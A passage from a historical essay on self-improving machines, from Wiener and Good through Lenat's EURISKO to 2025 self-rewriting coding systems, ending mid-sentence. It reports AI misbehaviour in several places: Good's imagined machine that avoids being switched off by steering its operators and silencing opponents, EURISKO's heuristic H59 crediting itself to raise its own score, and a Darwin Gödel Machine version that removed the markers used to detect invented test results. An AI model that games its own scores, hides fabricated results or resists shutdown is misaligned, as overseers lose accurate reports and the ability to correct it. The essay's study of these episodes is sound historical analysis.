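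Wiener feared machines that act faster than people can follow, even if they aren't more intelligent than people. People might in principle understand everything such a machine does, but only long after it has finished, and to correct it they need information in time as well as the power to act. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he doesn't sense his body's position. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum output, unsold bottles might bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. Real wars couldn't teach it better, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first.

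Wiener concluded that people who can't intervene in time must first make certain that they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire". He also noted that slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, and he thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Good's condition of docility, five years later, requires this combination. The comparison with slavery is weaker than it looks, because a slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, whereas a machine's aims come from its makers. But it does show how hard it is to supervise someone who understands the work better than you do.

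Samuel replied in September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, unless it malfunctions, puts out only what people have put in. He argued that its apparent intentions are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who disagrees must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

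Samuel can't have meant by this that a machine never outdoes its programmer. Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) even credited Samuel's own program with helping to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in". Samuel's view makes most sense as a claim about responsibility. He had chosen the aim of winning and written the rule by which the program learned, so the moves were his doing even when he couldn't have found them himself. Blaming a machine for harm likewise excuses the person who gave it the aim or the rule.

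Samuel kept to this view for the next two decades. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he commented on an earlier paper by Wiener. He accused those who agreed with Wiener of "flaying the computer for man's failings" and described Wiener's later fears as an "almost paranoid obsession".

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less than this language suggests. A bottle factory with no will of its own can ruin its owner by continuing to do what he told it to do. In Wiener's examples, the trouble starts with the subsidiary intentions that Samuel described, because a machine can derive a disastrous step from a badly stated aim. In the earlier paper, from 1952, Wiener had traced the danger to "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than to any independent purpose in the machine. Both men therefore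 thought that the faults were human. They differed over whether people would notice a fault in time to correct it, and a theory of where intentions come from can't settle that.

Samuel also made the choice between magic and an illusory will sound more forced than it is. A programmer's intentions come partly from heredity and education, which he didn't choose, but nobody concludes that they belong to his parents and teachers. And even if Samuel was right about machines, the design loop could still work. If a programmer told a machine to design a better machine and it succeeded, the new machine would be better than the old one even though the intention was entirely the programmer's.

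Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he thought computers would always be far less compact and complex than the brain. In 1981 Samuel pointed out that engineers could now expect to put a million circuit elements on a chip one centimetre square, and conceded that this would have made Wiener's later fears much worse. Samuel still thought Wiener's earlier, calmer conclusion was correct.

### Good on doing only what the program says

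By 1962, Samuel's principle had become a saying that a computer will do only what somebody has programmed it to do, except when it goes wrong. Good remarked that early computers went wrong very often but never did anything intelligent when they did. He thought the saying had once been useful for explaining computers to beginners, but was becoming less so by the time he wrote.

Good thought that some machine proofs were better than the ones their programmers would have found. His example was a computer's proof that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles at its base. Schoolbook proofs often add a line down the middle of the triangle. The program instead compared the triangle AOB with the same triangle read backwards, BOA. The two are congruent because OA equals OB, OB equals OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the base angles are equal.

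He suggested in a note that people would tend to say a machine had made a judgement when its designers and programmers didn't fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected this to happen in machines that learn by reinforcement. His answer leaves the saying literally true, because the machine still follows its program. He denied only that the programmers must know what the result will be. This point matters for the design loop because a machine that produces only what its makers had already thought of is of little use as a designer.

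### Minsky's two requirements

In an article of September 1966, Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of artificial-intelligence research, wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. With a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. Minsky saw no inherent reason why a machine couldn't do this, but he judged existing programs "not quite smart enough" because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage.

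This resembles von Neumann's complexity threshold, below which automata can build only things simpler than themselves. Minsky applied the idea to improving programs instead of building machines, which brings it much closer to Good's argument. A threshold also explains why Minsky might have expected a sudden change, since a program that can improve only simpler programs will never improve itself, but a slightly more capable one can. He wrote that once people have devised programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

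As in Good's argument, crossing Minsky's threshold guarantees only one improvement. Suppose a program of 1,000 instructions can improve any program up to that length. If it rewrites itself, grows to 2,000 instructions, and can then improve programs of up to 1,500, it is better than before but can no longer improve itself. Minsky's process continues only if the program's skill keeps up with its own complexity, and the passage gives no reason to expect this or to expect the process to be rapid.

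Good had already discussed the second requirement in his IBM lecture. In 1962 he added a test for programs that sort objects into classes. The program can check whether the members of each class also resemble one another in properties it didn't use for sorting. For instance, if a program sorted animals by their teeth, a shared diet within each class would be a good sign. Most other tasks still had no such test.

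Minsky doubted whether people could keep control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to", and thought that the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change human activities and aspirations. He gave no date in that passage, though Darrach (1970) later quoted him in *Life* magazine on what would happen in "three to eight years". Some readers outside the field believed him. *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age*, an article addressed to designers of everything from toys to cities, quoted his sentence about rapid evolution and called on them to feel some urgency.

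### Safeguards by 1980

Good returned to the subject in a 1970 paper on the future social effects of computers, which lukeprog quotes at length. He argued that it was not too early to consider the effects of an ultraintelligent machine, even if one was unlikely to arrive soon, because those effects would be enormous, "good or bad". He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he wanted someone to start an association for the purpose.

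Good also explained why people couldn't rely on switching the machine off. The machine could recommend who should operate it and suggest paying them well. It could choose older men, who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the motivation of machines, as they should with politicians.

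This machine needs no intelligence explosion, and it needs no force until the last step. It does need people who are used to taking its advice, and a motive for staying switched on, which Good didn't explain. The story reverses his 1965 paper, in which the ultraintelligent machine was to advise people on how to keep it under control. In the 1970 story, the machine escapes their control by giving advice. If both are possible, the advice would be useful only if people knew which kind of machine was giving it.

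Good then considered what would be left if machines took over and people died out. If machines can't be conscious, their society would be complex and interesting, but no one would be there to appreciate it. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero. He ranked it above many human societies, whose value he considered negative because most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. But compared with a future in which most people live well, a world worth zero would be an enormous loss.

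### What computer scientists expected in 1972

Something like the discussion Good wanted took place two years later, in June 1972, when ten men met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to consider the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed the meeting from archives. Donald Michie, who directed machine-intelligence research at Edinburgh and had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park during the war, organised it and included Good's paper on the first ultraintelligent machine in the readings. Everyone he invited worked in or close to the field except Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, who came as a "lay assessor". The director of the villa thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

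The risks the group listed included losing control of systems too complex to understand, autonomous networks that run cities without regard for human values, tools for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. None of the risks Powell reports involves machines designing better machines, although Good's paper was on the reading list. John McCarthy, who had helped to found the field, said that it was "too early to speculate", and the joint conclusion contained no commitment to further work. Powell calls it disingenuous to say it was too early, and attributes the claim partly to fears about funding. The list of risks supports her, since a group that named so many dangers was evidently able to speculate. But its members could have listed the dangers in good faith and still believed that nobody yet knew enough to prevent them.

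Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. A wider group of 67 British and American computer scientists, all working in or near machine intelligence, answered the same survey that year. Michie published the forecasts as a graph without exact percentages, which AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* estimates from the graph.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How long until a computing system shows intelligence at the adult human level? | Roughly equal groups for 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, and almost nobody for less than 20 |
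| Will success enhance human intellectual and cultural life, leave it unaffected or cause it to atrophy? | Most chose "enhance" |
| How large is the risk that intelligent machines will ultimately take over human affairs? | About half of those who replied chose "negligible", most of the rest "substantial" and a few "overwhelming" |

Good had thought it more probable than not that ultraintelligent machines would exist by 2000. Around two-thirds of the people in the poll did not expect even human-level machines until about 2022 or later, so his forecast was much earlier than most specialists'. The answers on takeover are harder to interpret, because Michie didn't say how many people skipped the question, and the question didn't specify how a takeover would happen. Some of those who chose "substantial" may have had runaway machines in mind. Others may have been thinking of a danger Michie described,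 in which city dwellers come to depend on traffic, banking and police networks that nobody fully understands. As remedies, he proposed auditing computer programs and writing programs that explain other programs to their users.

The poll therefore shows that many specialists took seriously the claim that machines would surpass human intelligence, and that close to half of those who answered thought a takeover was a real risk. It does not show how many of them believed that machines would design successively better machines.

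### Predicting the machine, or asking it

In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz took up Good's argument in his paper *The Ignorance Explosion*. Good had written that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Lukasiewicz wrote that this might be true, but that the machine might instead take over and make the human race redundant. He added that a "merely intelligent man" probably could not predict the effects of an ultraintelligent device, though the temptation to speculate seemed irresistible.

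Lukasiewicz was right that we can't predict the details, but we can sometimes predict the broad outcome. A weak chess player who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win, and Lukasiewicz's own two outcomes are predictions of this kind. Our limited foresight is also a poor reason to do nothing, since it applies equally to people who expect the machine to be helpful.

No association of the kind Good had asked for existed by 1980, or for at least a decade afterwards. In 1982 he considered how to make a machine ethical. He suggested giving it many examples of behaviour that people call ethical, together with discussions of ethics, and having it work out one or more consistent general theories detailed enough to apply to most realistic situations. He also wrote that, since philosophers had failed to settle such questions in 2,500 years, perhaps people should first build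 an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. He said only that nobody could rule this approach out.

The second suggestion has the same weakness as Good's condition of docility, because people would have to trust the machine before it had told them what a trustworthy machine is like. Its answer would also be hard to check. Ashby's amplifier could find solutions that its designer couldn't, provided that he could recognise one when it appeared. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found, but philosophers have disagreed about ethics for 2,500 years and have no agreed test for a correct theory. They might reject an ultraintelligent machine's answer when it was right, or accept it when it was wrong. The first suggestion partly avoids this problem, since people can compare the machine's theory with examples it hasn't seen. But that shows only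 whether the machine has learned what people call ethical, and people often disagree about that too.

### The sceptics

Hubert Dreyfus, James Lighthill, Joseph Weizenbaum and Jacob Schwartz were among the best-known sceptics of these years. They doubted that machines would soon reach human-level intelligence, or objected to what people would do with them. None of the four focused mainly on the idea of machines designing better machines.

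Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued in 1965 that work on games, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition was stagnating after its early successes. He thought that people, unlike programs, could tell what is essential in a situation from what is accidental, and that they stay dimly aware of a great deal at the edge of attention, where a program must search through possibilities. He later attacked the field's assumptions that rules and symbols can express all knowledge and that the world consists of separate facts which separate symbols can represent.

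An example that Michie took from the computer scientist Terry Winograd shows what worried Dreyfus. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". The grammar is the same in both cases, but readers know at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first and the women in the second. The knowledge needed to tell them apart extends into almost every corner of social and political life. Michie also thought a machine that could go to the tobacconist and back would be much harder to build than one that could go to the moon and back, because the trip to the moon has fewer surprises. He concluded that programs needed far more knowledge, but Dreyfus suspected that much of it could never be put into a program.

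Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which examines the forms of information processing supposedly unique to humans. Dreyfus had not ruled out intelligent machines altogether, but he thought progress in the harder areas would have to wait for a different sort of computer, for which the brain was the only existing model. His objection therefore counts much more against ordinary programs than against Good's brain-like network.

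Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT, objected to how people used and thought about computers. In his 1972 paper on the computer's effect on society, which Michie also put on the Lake Como reading list, he urged people to consider the computer's side effects and what it was doing to "man's image of himself". According to Powell, Weizenbaum wanted human answers to human questions and didn't trust computer scientists to protect the public from their own work. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he condemned them as an "artificial intelligentsia" that failed to ask what its research would do to people. His objections didn't depend on machines improving themselves, though they would become more urgent if machines did.

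Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist, was a critic of artificial intelligence, but he accepted Good's argument about what would follow the first machine. He wrote in 1987 that if people could create artificial intelligences at all, there was little reason to doubt that early successes could lead swiftly to superintelligences, which would explore mathematical and engineering alternatives far faster than people can. He expected this to produce a new economics, a new sociology and a new history.

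The few direct objections to the loop from these years are brief. In a note to Good's 1962 essay, the editor suggested that some scientific problems might defeat even a very good machine. R. A. Fairthorne warned Good privately that experiments on small artificial neural networks might be very misleading about large ones, as small models can mislead mechanical engineers. Good reported the warning in a footnote. It applies to any machine that tests a successor's design on a small scale, because the design might fail at full size.

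The work of Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, provided the basis for a more serious objection, although he was not writing about self-improving machines. Britain's Science Research Council had been receiving more and more applications in artificial intelligence and asked him to assess the field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1973) judged that results had fallen far short of what researchers had promised. He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies with each additional choice. A machine that designs machines must also search among possibilities. If each generation of designs has ten times as many options as the last, and the designer searches them only twice as fast, each improvement will take five times as long as the one before.

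Michie, who called the combinatorial explosion the field's natural enemy, thought knowledge could defeat it. The program DENDRAL identified chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. One compound's formula allowed 11,428,365 structures. DENDRAL's theory of chemical stability, together with one kind of measurement, reduced these to 22,366, and a second kind of measurement left only one.

His other example was the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which leaves 62 squares. Trying every arrangement is hopeless on a large board, but noticing the colours of the squares makes the search unnecessary. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, no arrangement can work.

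A machine that could make such observations about its own design might keep improving despite the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described. But people had supplied the knowledge in both of Michie's examples. Some descriptions of the game of Nim also make its winning strategy trivial to calculate, but Michie wrote in 1973 that a program that could invent such a description was "yet to be devised".

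## Programs that tried to improve themselves, 1958 to 1987

By the time Michie wrote this, programmers had been trying for about fifteen years to make programs do part of their own programming. The results were mostly poor, but they provided evidence from working machines, which nearly all the arguments about the design loop lacked.

### Changing instructions at random

In the summer of 1957 R. M. Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a much simpler imaginary computer called Herman, with a "teacher" and a "learner" attached. His reason, as quoted in the Harvard Crimson, was that people who want a machine to translate languages or practise a profession must either reduce the work to an exact science or build a machine that can do things "without being told precisely how".

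Herman ran a program, the teacher checked the result, and the learner changed some instructions before the next attempt. For each place in the program, the learner became more likely to use the instruction most often associated with success. Friedberg published the first results in January 1958 and called the success limited. Herman failed several hundred thousand times before it first succeeded at one of the simplest tasks he could think of.

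Part of the trouble is that an instruction is seldom good or bad by itself. An instruction to add two numbers helps only if earlier instructions have fetched the right numbers. A program with nineteen right instructions out of twenty still fails, and the nineteen get no credit.

Harder tasks make this much worse. Suppose a random program has one chance in 300,000 of doing a simple task. A task made of two such parts, with no credit until both work, would take about 90 billion attempts. If the teacher could mark each part separately, about 600,000 would do. Ashby had reached the same conclusion about his amplifier, and Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, then examined ways of partitioning problems. They also ran machines without the scoring of instructions, and the comparison suggested that scoring can help. That is a weak test, and a better one would compare the learner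 with a machine that guesses a whole new program every time.

Friedberg's experiments tested whether a machine can usefully modify its own program, and found that it can, but only barely. They didn't test whether such improvements could compound, because the learner was outside Herman, and no change to Herman's program could make the learner better at choosing changes.

### Samuel's checkers player

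Samuel told Wiener that machines put out only what people have put in. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described what he had put into his own program: the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features of the board that might matter. He didn't tell it how much each feature mattered, or whether the feature was good or bad. It could learn to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of play.

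Samuel's program could set the weights in its scoring formula, but Samuel supplied the features and described his list as both redundant and incomplete. If an important feature was missing, the program could not add it through practice.

The formula was a weighted sum, which also limited what the program could learn. Suppose two features can each be +1 or −1, and a position is good whenever they have the same sign. With weights *a* and *b*, the formula gives *a* + *b* when both are +1 and −(*a* + *b*) when both are −1. At least one of these good positions must therefore score zero or less, whatever the weights, so a program that can change only its weights will never learn the rule.

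Samuel later replaced the sum with "signature tables", which hold a separate value for each combination of features. In his 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he judged the tables far superior to the old formula. The program played much better, though it still couldn't beat checkers masters. It had surpassed Samuel at checkers, but the tables were his idea, and the program couldn't redesign itself.

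### Engelbart's plan to leave people in

In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed that a research group build computer tools for its own kind of work and use them to build better ones, a process he later called bootstrapping. People would continue to do the designing. The process resembles Butler's 1865 account of people who invent extra limbs and become better at inventing them, but Engelbart meant to organise it as a project.

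Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute built tools, including the computer mouse and a system for editing and linking documents on a screen, and used them in its own work. This is weak evidence that improvements can compound when people, rather than machines, design the tools, because showing that would require measuring whether each set of tools made the next one quicker to build.

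### AM and the discovery of numbers

Douglas Lenat's programs came much closer to what Good had in mind. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes an early one that he wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford. It simulated about a hundred experts working together to write a program. The simulated experts reproduced a well-known program that learned to recognise arches made of blocks, but they could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each one only the facts needed for that task. He decided that his next program should not work towards a predetermined result.

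Lenat gave AM, the Automated Mathematician, 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and 243 heuristics. One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept. Another was to try a more general version of a concept that had very few examples. AM kept a list of possible tasks, worked on the most promising, and added new tasks based on the results.

Its best run of discoveries went roughly like this:

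1. AM had a test for whether two lists are identical. It loosened the test and got one for whether two lists have the same length.
2. A rule called CANONIZE looked for a way to turn lists of the same length into identical lists. AM replaced every item with the symbol T, so any list of four things became T, T, T, T.
3. Lenat named these standard lists "numbers". Operations on lists now served as arithmetic, and AM went from addition to multiplication.
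4. AM examined multiplication in reverse, which gave it the divisors of a number. It then picked out the numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes.
5. It tried adding primes together and proposed that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians know this as Goldbach's conjecture.

AM produced the conjecture but did not prove it, and all of this mathematics was already known. But AM had started without the concept of numbers. Haase (1987) recalled in *Discovery Systems* that when the program appeared in 1976, it seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep".

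After about 200 discoveries, AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat attributed the decline to AM moving into arithmetic with rules written for sets. He wrote some rules for arithmetic, and the rate rose slightly. The obvious next step was to have the program write such rules itself.

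### Heuristics applied to heuristics

Lenat started work on EURISKO in 1976. It took him years to get useful results, which he described in 1983. *EURISKO* describes how the program stores everything it knows, whether a number, a weapon or a heuristic, as a record divided into named slots. A heuristic has separate slots for a quick check of whether it might apply, a slower check of whether it does, and the various things it can do, such as define a concept or propose a conjecture. Other slots give its worth, from 0 to 1,000, and its creator, either a person or the heuristic that produced it.

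EURISKO stores each heuristic like any other concept, so other heuristics can examine, alter and judge it. In Lenat's example, EURISKO had used a rule called H12 many times. Under another rule, anything that has often worked is worth trying to generalise, so EURISKO generalised H12 by changing an AND in its quick check for relevance to an OR. The new version passed this check much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before, and EURISKO deleted it.

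EURISKO then wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. Another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. The program gave each rule only some chance of being followed, recorded how well the rules worked, and eventually kept the first and a variant of another. In an earlier paper, *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat had called heuristics "compiled hindsight", a description that fits these rules.

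EURISKO changed the rules by which it changed its rules, which is the kind of self-improvement that can compound. Good had described such a hierarchy in his IBM lecture, and EURISKO was a working example. Its yield was small, though. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory, and AM had stopped for lack of such rules.

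EURISKO, which Lenat wrote in Lisp, could also edit parts of its own code, but it was worst at this, the ability the design loop needs most. It found that one of Lisp's equality tests was a faster, stricter version of another, and went through its code swapping them. A few swaps improved the program, but most swaps to the faster test introduced bugs, and most swaps to the slower one were useless. Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop as data so that EURISKO could rewrite it. He reports that this "has always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to the program's inadequate grasp of programming.

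### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game. In the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the game *Traveller*, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Players choose about fifty features for each ship, and a fleet can have a hundred ships. Fleet design largely determines who wins.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and searched for a rule that explained the result. It used these rules to guide the next changes. Johnson reports about 10,000 battles, and Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing time.

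EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most other entrants brought about twenty fast ships with one enormous gun each. The game's designers had modelled the problem by computer and concluded that about twenty giant ships was best. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about 5, which left 81 against 15. After three more exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships and its opponent had 1.

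In one of EURISKO's simulated battles, a tiny lifeboat was the only survivor of its fleet, and the enemy couldn't hit it. The program made such a ship a regular part of the fleet, then designed another solely to destroy lifeboats.

Lenat's program Eurisko won the 1981 Traveller tournament, although Lenat had never played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of very fast ships with no armour. According to Johnson, the organisers then said they would discontinue the tournament if Lenat entered and won a third time, so he stopped entering.

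Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the win and EURISKO with about 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone. He went through the program's results after every 12 hours or so of running, or about a hundred times over 1,300 hours. He deleted rules that he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. He wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the significance of most of them.

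These percentages are a judgement rather than a measurement. Lenat doesn't report a run in which he left EURISKO alone, which would have shown how far the program could get without him. He did say that some of the errors he removed would have wasted "inordinate amounts of time". When a system works by making changes and keeping the best, a person with good taste who checks it every morning is a large part of that system.

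The 1982 win is more interesting evidence of compounding than the first. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, and that in 1981 EURISKO couldn't have found a winning fleet in a week. It managed in 1982 because some of its general rules still worked, such as the rule that the best choice is usually nearly extreme but not quite (for example, 96 ships when the limit is 100). So what EURISKO learned in one round made the next round shorter. But Lenat had also learned a good deal by then and didn't have to type in the 146 concepts again, and this was only one step of compounding.

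EURISKO helped beat the human entrants at one game, mainly by finding loopholes in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admitted that little of this applied to real navies. He thought the program had an advantage because it lacked the common sense that led people to build ordinary fleets.

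### The rule that took the credit

EURISKO also found loopholes in its own rules. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of nearly 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but couldn't at first see what made it so good. They then found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

EURISKO produced many rules and kept those with high scores, so a rule that raised its own score would do well even if it discovered nothing. H59 could therefore cheat without intent and without anyone having programmed it to. The same process had found the crew of 101, a loophole in the tournament's rules that helped Lenat win. H59 exploited a loophole in the only test EURISKO had of whether it was improving.

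Lenat found this kind of behaviour hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. He finally set aside a small amount of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. This was a sensible repair, but the program could no longer improve everything about itself. A self-improving machine's score may stop meaning anything if the machine can rewrite its own test of improvement, but a machine that can't rewrite the test can't correct any mistakes in it.

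EURISKO also wrote a heuristic for eliminating all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible, and this heuristic was one of the first that the program eliminated.

### Why progress stalled

Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM And Eurisko Appear To Work*, attributed AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat's explanation of why new heuristics were so much harder to find than new mathematics is one of the project's most valuable results.

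AM worked on short pieces of Lisp code that defined mathematical ideas, rather than on the ideas themselves. The definition of a set of sets, for example, is a line or two that checks whether something is a set and whether everything in it is also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in one place produces a sensible new concept. Small changes like this often produced sensible concepts because mathematicians' ideas are short and natural to write in Lisp, which grew out of mathematics. AM's success was therefore partly due to a lucky choice of language.

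As AM built new concepts from old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a blind change to that much code usually breaks it. Blind changes worked even less well on heuristics, since many had conditions or actions more than a page long. When Lenat applied heuristics to one another, the results were terrible "time after time".

To fix this, Lenat divided each heuristic into many small slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and useful changes became common again. EURISKO eventually proposed some new slots itself. For example, when it was designing circuits and the list of parts for each device grew too long, it divided the list into gates, wires and so on. But Lenat had spent years working out most of the slots by hand. As with Samuel's tables, the program improved within a given scheme, but the big step forward came from a person changing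 it.

Lenat thought such a program was best suited to little-explored fields where it could run its own experiments and where there were too many possibilities for a person to search. He thought *Traveller* and the design of three-dimensional computer chips fitted these criteria best, and they were also where EURISKO had done best. He conceded that this reasoning was circular, because he had based the criteria on the same successes and failures.

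Haase, who rebuilt parts of both programs at MIT, explained AM's failure differently. He thought of discovery as a cycle in which a program's new concepts become the raw material for the next ones. Without this cycle, a program that combines a hundred concepts in pairs can make at most 10,000 combinations. If it can also combine the results, the next round allows 100 million. AM's most important step, from lists to numbers, broke the cycle. CANONIZE worked by making small changes to the structure of lists, but the lists of T's it produced had no structure left to change, so it could be useful only once, and AM used it only once. Nothing in AM linked a row of four T's to everything else that comes in fours, and Lenat made that link himself when he called the rows numbers.

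These explanations are compatible. Haase's also applies to Good's argument, which holds only if the same process can improve each new machine in turn.

Another obstacle is the work needed to test heuristics. In his paper, Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to use the heuristic to create and test a dozen concepts before it can tell whether the heuristic is any good. If the same ratio holds one level up, testing a rule for finding heuristics takes a hundred times as much work as testing a concept, and the next level takes a thousand times as much. The compounding is supposed to come from these higher levels, so each improvement there has to be very useful to justify the work of testing it.

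Other researchers complained that nobody could tell exactly what Lenat's programs had done. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. For example, Johnson attributes the discovery of primes to a heuristic about looking for extreme cases, whereas Haase attributes it to one about concepts that partly overlap. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand why it worked and why it stopped. That seems a little hard on Lenat, who spent more than six years on the question. Haase thought his persistence unusual in a field where people tended to abandon a program after a few good examples. But Dietterich was right that the field needed controlled comparisons, and nobody had done any to test the role of Lenat's own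 judgement.

### Learning how to learn

In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber, then a student in Munich, wrote a diploma thesis on learning how to learn. He proposed to breed programs by random variation and selection, then to apply the same method to the programs that do the breeding, and to the ones that breed those, with no fixed top level. This is a very pure form of the claim about compounding. Schmidhuber's learner was meant to get better at learning, which Friedberg's could never do. Testing would take a lot of computing time, as it had for Lenat, because the only way to find out whether one breeding program is better than another is to let both breed for a while and compare the offspring.

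### Programs that rewrite themselves now

Programs have become much better at changing code without breaking it, the task at which EURISKO failed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, uses a language model to write software and to rewrite its own code. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score rose from 20 to 50 percent on one standard set of problems, SWE-bench, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on another, Polyglot. The language model and the procedure for choosing which versions to build on never changed, so the gains came from better use of a fixed ability. One version also cheated in a way that resembled H59. The researchers had set the system the task of no longer inventing results for tests it hadn't run, and this version scored well by removing the markers they used to detect invented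 results. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from the same year, sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on. It found a faster way to do one of the calculations involved, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Halving the training time would take about 69 savings of that size.

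## Popular books, magazines and novels, 1964 to 1988

General readers rarely saw Good's paper or Lenat's reports on EURISKO. They learned about intelligent machines from magazines, paperbacks, films and television. Some writers for these audiences included Good's reason for expecting a runaway increase in intelligence, which was that machines could design better machines. More often, they used only his term or his conclusion that machines would surpass people.

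### Lem's black box

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem published *Summa Technologiae*, a long work of non-fiction about the future of technology, in 1964. According to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026), the book went almost unnoticed and did not appear in full in English until 2014. Its proposed way of making a machine cleverer than its makers differs from Good's.

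Lem took up Ashby's 1956 idea of an intelligence amplifier and suggested that people might never need to know how one works. They could treat it as a black box and judge it only by its results. He thought this was possible because evolution had produced the human brain without plans or calculations, and people use their brains without seeing how they work. Lem saw no reason why engineers could not imitate evolution and produce something better, since he considered human beings a rather ordinary result of it.

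Lem also expected a machine that works "more or less" well to be easier to produce than one that reasons by strict logic, because evolution had produced the approximate kind first. He named Rosenblatt's perceptron as a promising start. Brown credits him with anticipating deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. This is partly right, since nobody writes out what a modern network learns, as Lem predicted. But its developers usually adjust the connections by calculation instead of breeding many machines and keeping the best.

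Lem illustrated the gradual approach to intelligence with a giant gramophone that holds a hundred trillion recorded answers. It understands nothing, and it soon runs out of answers when questions refer back to earlier ones, because it then needs a separate answer for each possible conversation. If there were only 100 possible questions, conversations of seven questions would use up all the recordings. The designer therefore adds the ability to link facts, draw conclusions and recognise the same question in different words. After many such changes the gramophone has become an intelligent machine, though nobody can say when it began to think.

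In this story a person makes every improvement. Lem's black box is also a problem for Good's version of the loop. In 1962 Good wanted to teach a machine its own construction and then ask it for a better design. But people can't teach a machine its construction if they don't understand it themselves. The machine would have to study itself from scratch, or make changes and test them, which is slow. Lem's method could therefore produce a machine more intelligent than people without making the next one any easier to produce.

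Lem dismissed the idea that thinking machines would revolt, which he thought came from imagining machines as people. But he did expect surprises and dangers that "we cannot even imagine today".

### Cade's race between nations

In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that national rivalry would force governments to build machines of superhuman intelligence. lukeprog quotes the argument at length, and it runs roughly as follows:

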